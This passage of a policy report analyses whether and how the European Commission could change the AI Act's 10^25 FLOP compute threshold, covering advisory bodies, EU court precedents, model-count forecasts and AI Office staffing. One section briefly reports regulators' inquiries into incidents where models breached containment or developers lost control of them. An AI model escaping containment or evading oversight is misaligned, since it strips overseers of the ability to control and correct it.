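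The European Commission says it selected the 174 members from more than 700 applications. The permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards organisations. Dantas, a member who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, describes the first meeting in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also members.

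The AI developers among the members know how much compute they used to train their models, and they have a direct interest in where the threshold is set. Dantas points out that members receive no funding for their work, which is a much smaller problem for a company with a policy team than for a small civil society group. In a consultation on training compute, the most detailed submissions would probably come from the companies the threshold affects, so the Commission would need an independent way to check those submissions.

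The call for Forum members closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint them until June 2026. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups complained to the AI Office about the delay and the lack of information.

At its first meeting, on 19 June 2026, the Forum spent the afternoon on draft guidelines for high-risk systems. At its second, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for the non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the analytics company Starkdata as co-chair for the commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

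The November meeting also covered recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents, industrial applications and the automation of AI research. Some of this is close to what the Commission would need to describe the state of the art under Article 51(3). However, the AI Office offered two other topics for discussion as possible areas of advice, AI companions and AI agents. The Commission's summary of the meeting does not mention the threshold.

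### The Scientific Panel

Of the three advisory bodies, the Scientific Panel has the mandate most relevant to the threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, its tasks include advising the AI Office on "the classification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and helping to develop methods for evaluating models' capabilities, including benchmarks. The article doesn't name the compute threshold, but the 10^25 presumption is one of the Act's classification rules, and the list of tasks is not exhaustive. The Panel could therefore advise on a new figure and on the benchmarks and indicators that Article 51(3) allows the Commission to supplement.

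The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the search for members on 16 June 2025, and its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The Panel has 60 members, the maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

The European Commission lists "compute measurement" among the areas of expertise of the Panel's members. They include Yoshua Bengio, who supported a revision of the threshold in 2025, and José Hernández-Orallo, who was lead author of the JRC's first study of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their earlier views do not commit the Panel.

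*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the Panel works. Members cannot be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one if this could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. The AI Office and the JRC jointly run the Panel's secretariat.

For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays them if the AI Office requested the task. Members can also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation does not provide for payment in that case. The regulation leaves voting on ordinary opinions to the Panel's rules of procedure. These rules matter for an opinion on the threshold, because the view of three experts would carry less weight than one approved by most of the 60 members.

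The Panel can also gather evidence. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders, and the hearing's conclusions must be public. If the Panel needs information from a company, its rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it, provided at least a third of the members (20 if all seats are filled) authorise this. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and contributors can see the company's answers.

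The Panel could use this procedure to get training-compute figures that companies do not publish, but only with the Commission's cooperation. Members who began their own study of the threshold would apparently still need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they could use the procedure. The AI Office could also refuse the request for the figures.

The secretariat must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. If the Panel advised against a new threshold, Parliament and the Council could therefore usually read its reasons before deciding whether to object.

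### Alerts about individual models

The Panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90, but each alert concerns an individual model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model in Article 51. A majority of all members, 31 of 60, must approve the alert, which has to identify the provider and set out the relevant facts and reasons.

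The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. It can close the alert, or it can decide to seek information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. Before it launches any of these three measures, it must inform the AI Board, which can give its own opinion on the alert. These steps do not change the 10^25 threshold for other models.

If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP matched the most advanced models in capability tests, the Panel could issue an alert and the Commission could designate that model. A similar model from another company would still fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to consider it separately. The Commission would have to lower the threshold by delegated act to bring such models under the presumption.

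Alerts could still provide evidence for an amendment. Repeated alerts about highly capable models below 10^25 FLOP would suggest that the threshold was too high or that compute had become a poor proxy for capabilities. Alerts can't provide similar evidence that the threshold is too low, because the Panel has no procedure for reporting that a model above it is harmless. The provider has to make that argument itself under Article 52. To find out how often the threshold catches less capable models, the Commission would have to ask the Panel for general advice or commission a study.

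### The Panel's work in autumn 2026

So far, the Panel has focused on recent incidents and the risks of advanced models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to the Commission, they discussed incidents in which developers lost control of their models, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

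After that meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission does not mention questions about training compute. But the Panel influenced the AI Office's questions within weeks, and it could suggest questions about compute in the same way.

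The Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The AI Office also described its priorities for scientific advice, which the Commission's account does not list, and invited members to suggest further topics. Neither the threshold nor compute measurement is among the five areas, but the work on evaluations could supply some of the capability results that an amendment needs.

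### The Joint Research Centre's programme

The JRC has already produced expert work on the threshold. Its scientists have supported the Commission on the AI Act since 2020. According to an editors' note in Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), the JRC began an internal study of the technical questions in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, after the political agreement of December 2023. Two external experts helped with the study. The resulting 2024 report gave preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risks, and concluded that more research was needed.

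From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 external experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. They worked on methods for deciding which models count as general-purpose models and which of those pose systemic risk. They also contributed to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers. The main result was the collection of six reports that the JRC released in October 2025:

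- *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study by Erben and colleagues, covers how to measure training compute and when to update the threshold.
- *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* deals with which models count as general-purpose.
- A second framework, for modified models, deals with when changes in a model's behaviour make it a new model.
- *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* concerns the capabilities that the compute threshold stands in for.
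- *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* concerns safety tests.
- *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* concerns how widely people and businesses use a model.

In its announcement, the European Commission said it expected the findings to inform policy and regulatory work under the Act. But the editors write in their note that the reports' analysis and recommendations are the authors' opinions, on questions where the editors see no clear scientific consensus yet. They warn readers not to treat these opinions as the position of the Commission or the JRC editors. Erben and colleagues add that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim in their study.

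The Commission can therefore use the studies as evidence without having to follow their recommendations. A company could not insist on a threshold just because a JRC study had proposed it. If the Commission did adopt a study's recommendation, it would still have to explain in its own reasons why the evidence supported that choice.

The age of the work is a bigger problem. Under the timetable in the previous section, the Commission would adopt a new threshold in May 2027, almost two years after the expert pool finished. Erben and colleagues wrote that AI development was changing so quickly that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They also proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

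The Scientific Panel did not exist at the time of that proposal, but it could now do such a review. The AI Office could ask the Panel to update the compute study, with a rapporteur and two contributors doing most of the work. The JRC already helps run the Panel's secretariat, so the experts would have easy access to the earlier research.

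## How the EU courts would review the evidence

A government or company that objects to a new threshold can ask the EU courts to annul the delegated act. The case would normally start in the General Court, and its ruling could be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would check whether the Commission stayed within its delegated power, gave reasons, considered all the relevant facts and avoided a manifest (obvious) error in assessing them. They would not choose a better threshold themselves. If they annulled the act, the threshold would return to 10^25.

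### Power, purpose and reasons

An act that rewrote providers' duties, or exempted small companies from the presumption, would go beyond the Commission's power under Article 51(3).

A claimant could also argue that the Commission had used the power for the wrong purpose. In *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), a case about subsidies for cotton farmers, the Court of Justice required objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the main purpose differed from the stated one. Spain had no such evidence and lost on this point. French and German pressure for a higher threshold would not prove this either. An internal Commission paper showing that officials first decided to give European companies relief and then looked for technological reasons would be much more damaging.

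The duty to give reasons is fairly easy to meet. An institution adopting a measure of general application can describe the general situation and the measure's objectives without justifying every technical choice. The recitals of an amendment could therefore describe the growth of training compute without explaining why the Commission preferred 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. But the Commission would need that explanation in its files, because the Court of Justice held in the same case that institutions must be able to "produce and set out clearly and unequivocally the basic facts" behind a measure.

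### The missing labour costs

Spain won its case on those basic facts. The Council had decided that only 35% of the old cotton subsidy would still depend on growing cotton, and this part had to be large enough to keep the crop profitable. The Council relied on a Commission table that listed income of €1,789 per hectare and costs of €1,045. That left a margin of €744, between those for durum wheat (€334) and maize (€914).

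The table left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families. Spain put the full costs at €1,861.81 or more, which would turn the margin into a loss of at least €73. The Commission replied that the regional figures for labour were unreliable and hard to divide between crops. The Court of Justice held that labour costs were clearly relevant, however hard they were to obtain. It did not decide whose figures were right. The institutions had also failed to examine the effects on ginning plants, which process the cotton and have to be near the farms. The Court annulled the scheme but kept it in effect until the Council could replace it.

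The Commission could not defend a new threshold just by saying that companies keep their compute figures secret. It would have to show what it did to obtain or estimate those figures. A court would probably also treat capability test results for models near the threshold as relevant.

### Setting a number under uncertainty

A numerical limit can be lawful even if the evidence for it is uncertain. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld limits on MMT, a petrol additive that contains manganese. The limit was 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. No public or independent body had assessed the additive's effects on health, and studies by car makers reached very different conclusions from studies by MMT producers.

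Afton, a producer, argued that the limits had no scientific basis. The Court of Justice answered that more precise information about the right level could not exist because the nature of the harm was uncertain. It added that the limits were temporary and that the legislators had provided for a test method and a revision based on the results. The institutions had considered the available studies, and Parliament had heard Afton at a workshop.

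If the Commission published its estimates, explained their uncertainty and committed to a review, its new compute threshold would resemble the MMT limits in these respects. The precedent would still be weaker than this resemblance suggests, because Parliament and the Council set the MMT limits themselves, whereas the Commission would be using a delegated power that allows amendments only when necessary. The Court also relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities protect the public before they know the full extent of a risk. That principle would help the Commission defend a lower threshold, but not a higher one.

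The courts also accept that forecasts can be wrong. In the cotton case, the Court of Justice said it would fault a forecast only if it appeared manifestly incorrect on the information available at the time. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) extended this to information that should have been available. A threshold would therefore not become unlawful because an unexpected model was released after its adoption, but the Commission could lose if it had overlooked a published trend or recent test results.

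### Departing from scientific advice

Alpharma and Pfizer made antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 the Council banned four such additives, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, for fear that resistance would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. The court dismissed Pfizer's challenge to the ban (Times Higher Education, 2002).

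According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the Court of First Instance accepted that the institutions could disregard the committee's opinion, but they had to give specific reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion". If the Scientific Panel advised keeping 10^25 and the Commission chose 10^26, the Commission would need evidence of similar quality to the Panel's, and a paragraph about competitiveness would not meet this standard.

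In *Pfizer*, the court also clarified what counts as scientific advice. When Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, the committee replied only that it contained no new information. The court did not treat this as a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its rules of procedure or given reasons. It also refused to accept the views of another body, the Standing Committee, instead, because that body was not independent and did not publish its analysis. By the same reasoning, remarks at a Scientific Panel meeting would not amount to an opinion on the threshold, and the AI Board's view could not replace one.

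The AI Act does not require the Commission to consult the Panel before changing the threshold, but a claimant could rely on *Alpharma* to argue that it should. In that case, the Court of First Instance held that, where the facts are particularly complex, the institutions can withdraw a product's authorisation without an opinion from the competent scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances, even though the legislation did not require an opinion. It is uncertain whether the courts would extend this rule from feed additives to AI models. The Commission could avoid the question by asking the Panel for an opinion.

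The same judgment makes the better-regulation guidelines more useful to claimants. Courts can check whether a measure is consistent with guidelines an institution published on how it will use its discretion. If the Commission skipped the four-week feedback period without explanation, a claimant could rely on that omission, although the guidelines allow exceptions.

### The titanium dioxide case

The closest precedent for a challenge to a new threshold concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Companies persuaded the EU courts to annul part of a Commission delegated regulation because of a flaw in its scientific basis.

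In 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a weaker classification, as a suspected carcinogen. In October 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less.

The Commission and the committee relied on the Heinrich study, in which rats inhaled very fine titanium dioxide particles. Lungs can clear only a limited amount of dust. If the dose exceeds that limit, tumours may result from the overload and be weak evidence about the substance itself. The committee therefore calculated how much of the rats' capacity to clear dust the particles had filled, and found the overload acceptable.

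For this calculation, the committee converted the mass of the particles into a volume by dividing it by the density of single particles. But very fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so the clumps are less dense and the same mass takes up more room. The committee could therefore have underestimated the overload and placed too much trust in the study.

In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the classification on two grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the study's reliability and had broken the rule that only a substance with an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer can have this classification.

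France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the annulment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide*).

The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. The Court still found the annulment justified because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, having failed to examine whether clumping could affect its calculation. The Court did not need to rule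 on the "intrinsic property" ground.

### What this means for estimated compute figures

The committee erred by not examining a known factor that could have changed its conclusion. The Court of Justice did not object to the density figure itself, and regulators often have to simplify. The Commission can therefore use estimated compute figures, with their margins of error, if it examines the known ways they could be misleading.

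Suppose an outside estimate puts a model's pre-training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer used another 4 × 10^24 on synthetic data and fine-tuning. The model appears to be below 10^25, but its cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^25. If the Commission derived a new threshold from such estimates without considering the compute they leave out, it would repeat the committee's mistake. It would need to show that it had considered this omission and why its threshold was still reasonable, but it would not need to know the exact correction for every model.

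The Commission also remains responsible for what its experts overlook. The courts annulled the Commission's regulation because of the committee's omission. If officials copied figures from the 2025 JRC compute study, they would have to defend any gaps in it, including its lack of coverage of developments since its publication.

The law firm Altius, in *Titanium dioxide*, concludes from the case that regulators' discretion over complex science is broad but far from absolute. Where a court will find the limit is harder to predict. The General Court, the Advocate General and the Court of Justice disagreed about how far judges could review the same density calculation. Krajewski, in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, argues that scholars should look beyond the formulas in judgments to the institutional setting in which judges assess specialist evidence.

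The litigation was also slow compared with AI development. Almost six years passed between the adoption of the regulation and the final judgment. If frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of thousands in that time. The classification remained in force throughout the appeal, because under the Court's Statute a General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only after the appeal fails or the time for one runs out. A provider could ask for an interim suspension of a new threshold, but it would have to show an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm.

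### Who could challenge a new threshold

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge a delegated act without showing that it affects them. A company has to meet stricter conditions and usually has two months from publication to bring a case, plus short standard extensions.

Under the older condition, the act must be of "direct and individual concern" to the company. AI providers would rarely meet this condition. In the MMT case, the Court of Justice held that the limits affected Afton only as a producer, like any other current or future producer. Being able to identify all the companies concerned made no difference. Alpharma met the condition, partly because the ban had interrupted its application for a new authorisation. A provider whose rebuttal under Article 52 was pending when the threshold changed might make a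 similar argument.

Since 2009, however, a company has not had to show individual concern to challenge a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and does not entail implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court of Justice defined regulatory acts as acts of general application other than legislative ones. A delegated act amending the threshold would fit that definition.

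A provider newly covered by a lower threshold would probably meet the other two conditions, because it would have to notify the Commission without any further decision being made. The Commission might reply that its decision on a rebuttal is an implementing measure, which the provider should challenge instead. That reply seems weak if the provider accepts that its model has high-impact capabilities, or has no grounds for a rebuttal, because the Commission would then make no such decision.

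The provider would still have to win on the substance. It could hardly claim a legitimate expectation that the 10^25 threshold would last, since Article 51(3) provides for amending it. In the cotton case, the Court of Justice rejected such a claim because a prudent operator could have foreseen the reform. The provider could also argue that the new threshold was disproportionate, but the Commission could respond that providers of models that pose no systemic risk can rebut the presumption.

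A higher threshold would be much harder for private parties to challenge than a lower one. The providers it released from duties would have no reason to sue, and those with models still above it would keep the same duties. A civil society group worried about the models no longer covered would not be directly concerned in the legal sense. In practice, only a member state, Parliament or the Council could bring the case. The Commission is therefore more likely to be sued for lowering the threshold than for raising it, even if the evidence for both is equally weak.

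A provider could also challenge the threshold indirectly, by contesting a Commission fine and arguing that the threshold behind it was invalid. Afton went through a national court instead, but suitable national cases would be rare here because the Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Court of Justice allowed Afton's indirect challenge because Afton did not "undoubtedly" have the right to sue directly. A provider that clearly had this right would risk losing the chance to challenge the threshold indirectly if it missed the two-month deadline for suing directly.

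### Whether a court could force an amendment

Article 265 of the same Treaty allows an action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission does not define its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. A company can sue only over a failure to adopt an act addressed to it, though the courts have extended this to some acts that would directly and individually concern the company. A general change to the threshold would probably not qualify, but a member state or Parliament could sue over the failure to make one.

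The words "shall adopt" in Article 51(3) help a claimant who argues that the Commission has unlawfully failed to amend the threshold, but "when necessary" makes the case difficult. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act because it missed a fixed deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. It held that the Commission's wish to complete an impact assessment did not excuse the delay. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a claimant would have to prove that the duty to amend the threshold had already arisen.

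The courts also allow the Commission time to resolve scientific questions. From 1993 to 2001, the Commission considered a residue limit for medicines containing progesterone, citing conflicting scientific advice, and two drug companies sought damages for the delay. According to Just Food, the companies won at first instance but lost on appeal, where the judges held that the Commission needed sufficient discretion over when to set limits. That appeal, *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), concerned damages, so it is only an indirect guide to Article 265.

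To prove that an amendment was necessary, a claimant would need the same kind of capability results and compute figures that the Commission would need to adopt one. This evidence would have to be strong enough that the Commission could not reasonably decide to wait. A unanimous opinion from the Scientific Panel would help considerably. The Commission's tentative plan for a delegated act in 2026 would show that it had considered a change, but not that it had found one necessary.

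The Commission could also defeat the action by issuing a reasoned refusal, because it would then have defined its position. A member state might be able to challenge the refusal under Article 263, where the court would review it for manifest error. Even a successful claimant could not obtain a particular threshold. If France won a ruling that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art, the Commission would have to amend the threshold, but could lower it if the evidence supported that.

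## The case for raising the threshold to 10^26

The most detailed case for a higher threshold is in the JRC compute study, where Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In their view, 10^25 covers too many others, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Few people are available to assess these models, so assessing outdated ones leaves less time for new ones.

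### Following the frontier

The Commission could use a compute threshold to learn early what the next generation of AI can do. Only the largest training runs matter for that, so the threshold has to rise as they grow. If the aim were instead to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall over time, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level.

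Erben and colleagues favour a threshold that follows the most advanced models, partly because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track as algorithms improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports their case, because it is also relative to the most advanced models.

They see no clear answer to where the threshold should be and don't claim that science alone can settle it. They accept that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to include a broader range of models. The Commission therefore couldn't cite 10^26 as a measured boundary between dangerous and harmless models.

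Growth in training compute has probably left the threshold far below the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That December, legislators agreed on a threshold one fifth as large. If the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since then, 10^25 is now between a 320th and a 625th of the largest run. Restoring the original ratio would require a threshold of roughly 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27, so 10^26 is a cautious increase by this measure.

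Raising the threshold would remove some models from the class without making them any safer. Erben and colleagues reply that a model that was risky at its release may be less so two years later, because people build defences against new capabilities, sometimes with the help of other AI models. They also point out that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can still designate one individually. But designation takes staff time too, and the Commission has postponed further work on the criteria for it.

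### How the study would choose a number

The study's adjustment framework starts from the state of the industry in 2025. Training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, although the measurements were very uncertain. A few well-funded organisations trained the frontier models, and regulators had limited capacity to assess them. Erben and colleagues set three main objectives for a threshold under these conditions. It should cover the top models, stay stable over the review period, and match the regulator's resources.

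For coverage, the threshold should catch a chosen number of the most compute-intensive models in each assessment period. The study's summary gives 10 to 20, but its chapter on thresholds leaves the exact number to a market analysis of frontier developers. The Commission would have to do that analysis before it could defend a figure.

To remain stable between reviews, the threshold must still cover about the right number of models when the next review begins. Suppose the fifteenth-largest model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and the next review is six months away. At recent growth rates, training compute roughly doubles in six months, so the fifteenth-largest model at the next review would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold near that figure would cover fewer than fifteen models at first and about fifteen by the review.

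Under the framework, the regulator works out what resources it needs to assess frontier models. In their summary, Erben and colleagues also cite limited capacity as a reason to keep the number of covered models small. The Commission could therefore staff itself to assess the models above the threshold or set the threshold at a level its existing staff can handle, and the choice matters legally.

Three further considerations can shift the figure:

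- If assessments keep finding little risk in the models above the threshold, the regulator should raise it. If they find significant risks, the regulator should document these through tests and monitoring after release.
- Capabilities that once needed frontier compute will spread to smaller models. Erben and colleagues would respond to this mainly with other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower figure would also bring in many old models.
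- Training runs take two to six months, so a sudden change could catch a developer halfway through one. The regulator could publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to help companies plan.

Erben and colleagues also describe two developments that would undermine this approach. Developers might make large capability gains by refining existing models with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. Algorithms might also start to improve faster than compute grows, which Erben and colleagues considered the more pressing concern.

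### Three ways of keeping it current

The Commission could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then rise as training runs grow, without a new decision each time. But if the largest known run were 10^27 FLOP and a company announced one of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would jump from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. A provider preparing to comply for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer need to.

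Companies could also time their announcements to influence the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several frontier models to make the rule more robust. Their most serious criticism is that such a rule may overlook improvements in algorithms. The legal basis is also uncertain, since a formula would change the number without a new delegated act.

Another option is to review the threshold at fixed intervals, after consulting industry and technical experts. Officials would have time to examine the evidence, and companies would know when to expect a change. But companies could exploit the schedule when timing their development, and a breakthrough just after a review might go unaddressed for months.

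The remaining option is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Its staff could respond quickly and would build expertise that an occasional committee lacks. But the body would need substantial resources and clear procedures, and providers would have less warning of changes.

The study isn't entirely consistent about which of these is best. In the summary, Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year, led by the enforcement authority with input from technical experts, but in the chapter on thresholds they tentatively prefer continuous assessment. The two are compatible, since the summary also allows for ongoing expert work between reviews and an extra review when technology changes unexpectedly.

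At each review, they want the regulator to consider three kinds of evidence:

- the number of models above the current threshold
- the capability gains in recent models
- evidence that algorithms have become more efficient.

A rise in the number of models above the threshold supports raising it, while more efficient algorithms support lowering it. Capability results would show whether models near the threshold have kept up with the frontier. The number of models is the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to obtain, so the Commission may give it too much weight.

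The proposed schedule is also faster than the Commission can legally act. Under ordinary assumptions, adopting a delegated act takes at least seven and a half months from a complete draft, so even with two reviews a year, the Commission could make only about one amendment a year. The stability calculation must therefore cover more than six months. At recent rates, training compute would grow roughly ten- to fourteenfold between the first draft and a year after entry into force.

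### How many models exceed 10^25

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of AI models, is the main source of public counts of models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning cite Epoch counts of 4 such models for the end of 2023, 24 for the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Only two had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by then. The counts come from separate Epoch releases, so the increases between them are approximate.

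The April 2025 count is now twenty months old. Six of its 30 models had appeared in the previous two months. If new models had kept appearing at three a month, the total would be about 90 in December 2026. The Commission would need a current count before relying on any of these numbers.

Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their projections range from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch's count had already passed 25 in April 2025. The AI Office would have a very different workload with 2,007 models than with 50 or 100, so the Commission can use the forecast to support the claim that the number is growing, but not to decide how many assessors to hire.

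Kumar and Manning produced a narrower forecast in April 2025 by estimating how much computation the world would have for AI and dividing it among models:

1. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This combines a detailed estimate of 3.4 with the historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
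3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it.
4. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest model.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

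| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within the 90% intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they had used data from the same years to build the method. The result for the end of 2024 is a little more encouraging, because the median was 23 and Epoch had found 24. But they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

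The median forecasts for 2028, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, are more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch's main database includes only notable models, such as those with over a million monthly users or training costs above $1 million. Models near the frontier usually qualify, but smaller ones are easier to miss. By 2028, a model just above 10^25 will be far from the frontier, so the 10^25 forecast probably understates the true number more than the 10^26 forecast does.

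The forecast supports a higher threshold but also shows that 10^26 would quickly become outdated. Only two models exceeded 10^26 in April 2025. The median forecast rises through the study's target range of 10 to 20 models during 2026 and reaches 24 at the end of the year. If the Commission finished a draft in January 2027 and the new threshold took effect that August, the median forecasts imply that about 38 models would exceed it. A threshold of 10^26 would still meet the target if only half of those models were subject to the Act. Otherwise, the study's reasoning would support a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27.

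A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a steadier number of new models each year than a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The uncertainty is still large, with a 90% interval of 7 to 31 for 2027.

### Models counted and models subject to the Act

Kumar and Manning warn that their numbers are not a direct count of the models subject to the Act. Some models will be available only outside the EU, for example in China. Image and video generators may exceed the compute threshold without counting as general-purpose models. Models from before August 2025 are still in their grace period. The rules might also discourage some companies from releasing models above the threshold.

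The forecasts could also be too low, because they leave out modified models, and a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties.

The totals are also cumulative, so they include models that providers have since withdrawn. One provider can have several models and may use much of the same risk documentation for all of them. For planning, the Commission would need the number of models on the EU market by provider and training compute. It is better placed than outside researchers to compile these figures because providers must notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP.

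### The AI Office's capacity

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The number who can examine advanced models may be slightly smaller. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

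Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the units for compliance and for the risks of advanced models had 71 people in total, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. Those posts may be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported earlier that the AI Office had attracted good technical researchers but had not yet hired a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

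If every model in Kumar and Manning's median forecast were subject to the Act, the 36 people in the evaluation unit would have to cover 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026, or about two models each. With a threshold of 10^26, they would have to cover 24, or two models for every three people. The planned posts would increase the staff of the two units by 56%, while the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 grows by 52% during 2027. Recruitment would roughly match the growth in models but wouldn't make up the existing shortage.

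These ratios overstate the problem somewhat. Erben and colleagues refer to a "conformity assessment" for each model, but the Act uses that term for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models evaluate the models and manage the risks themselves, without needing the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission chooses which models to examine. The Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 and concentrate on the 20 most advanced models, while the other providers still carried out their duties. But additional models would still bring notifications, incident reports and rebuttals, which take time to process.

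### France, Germany and industry

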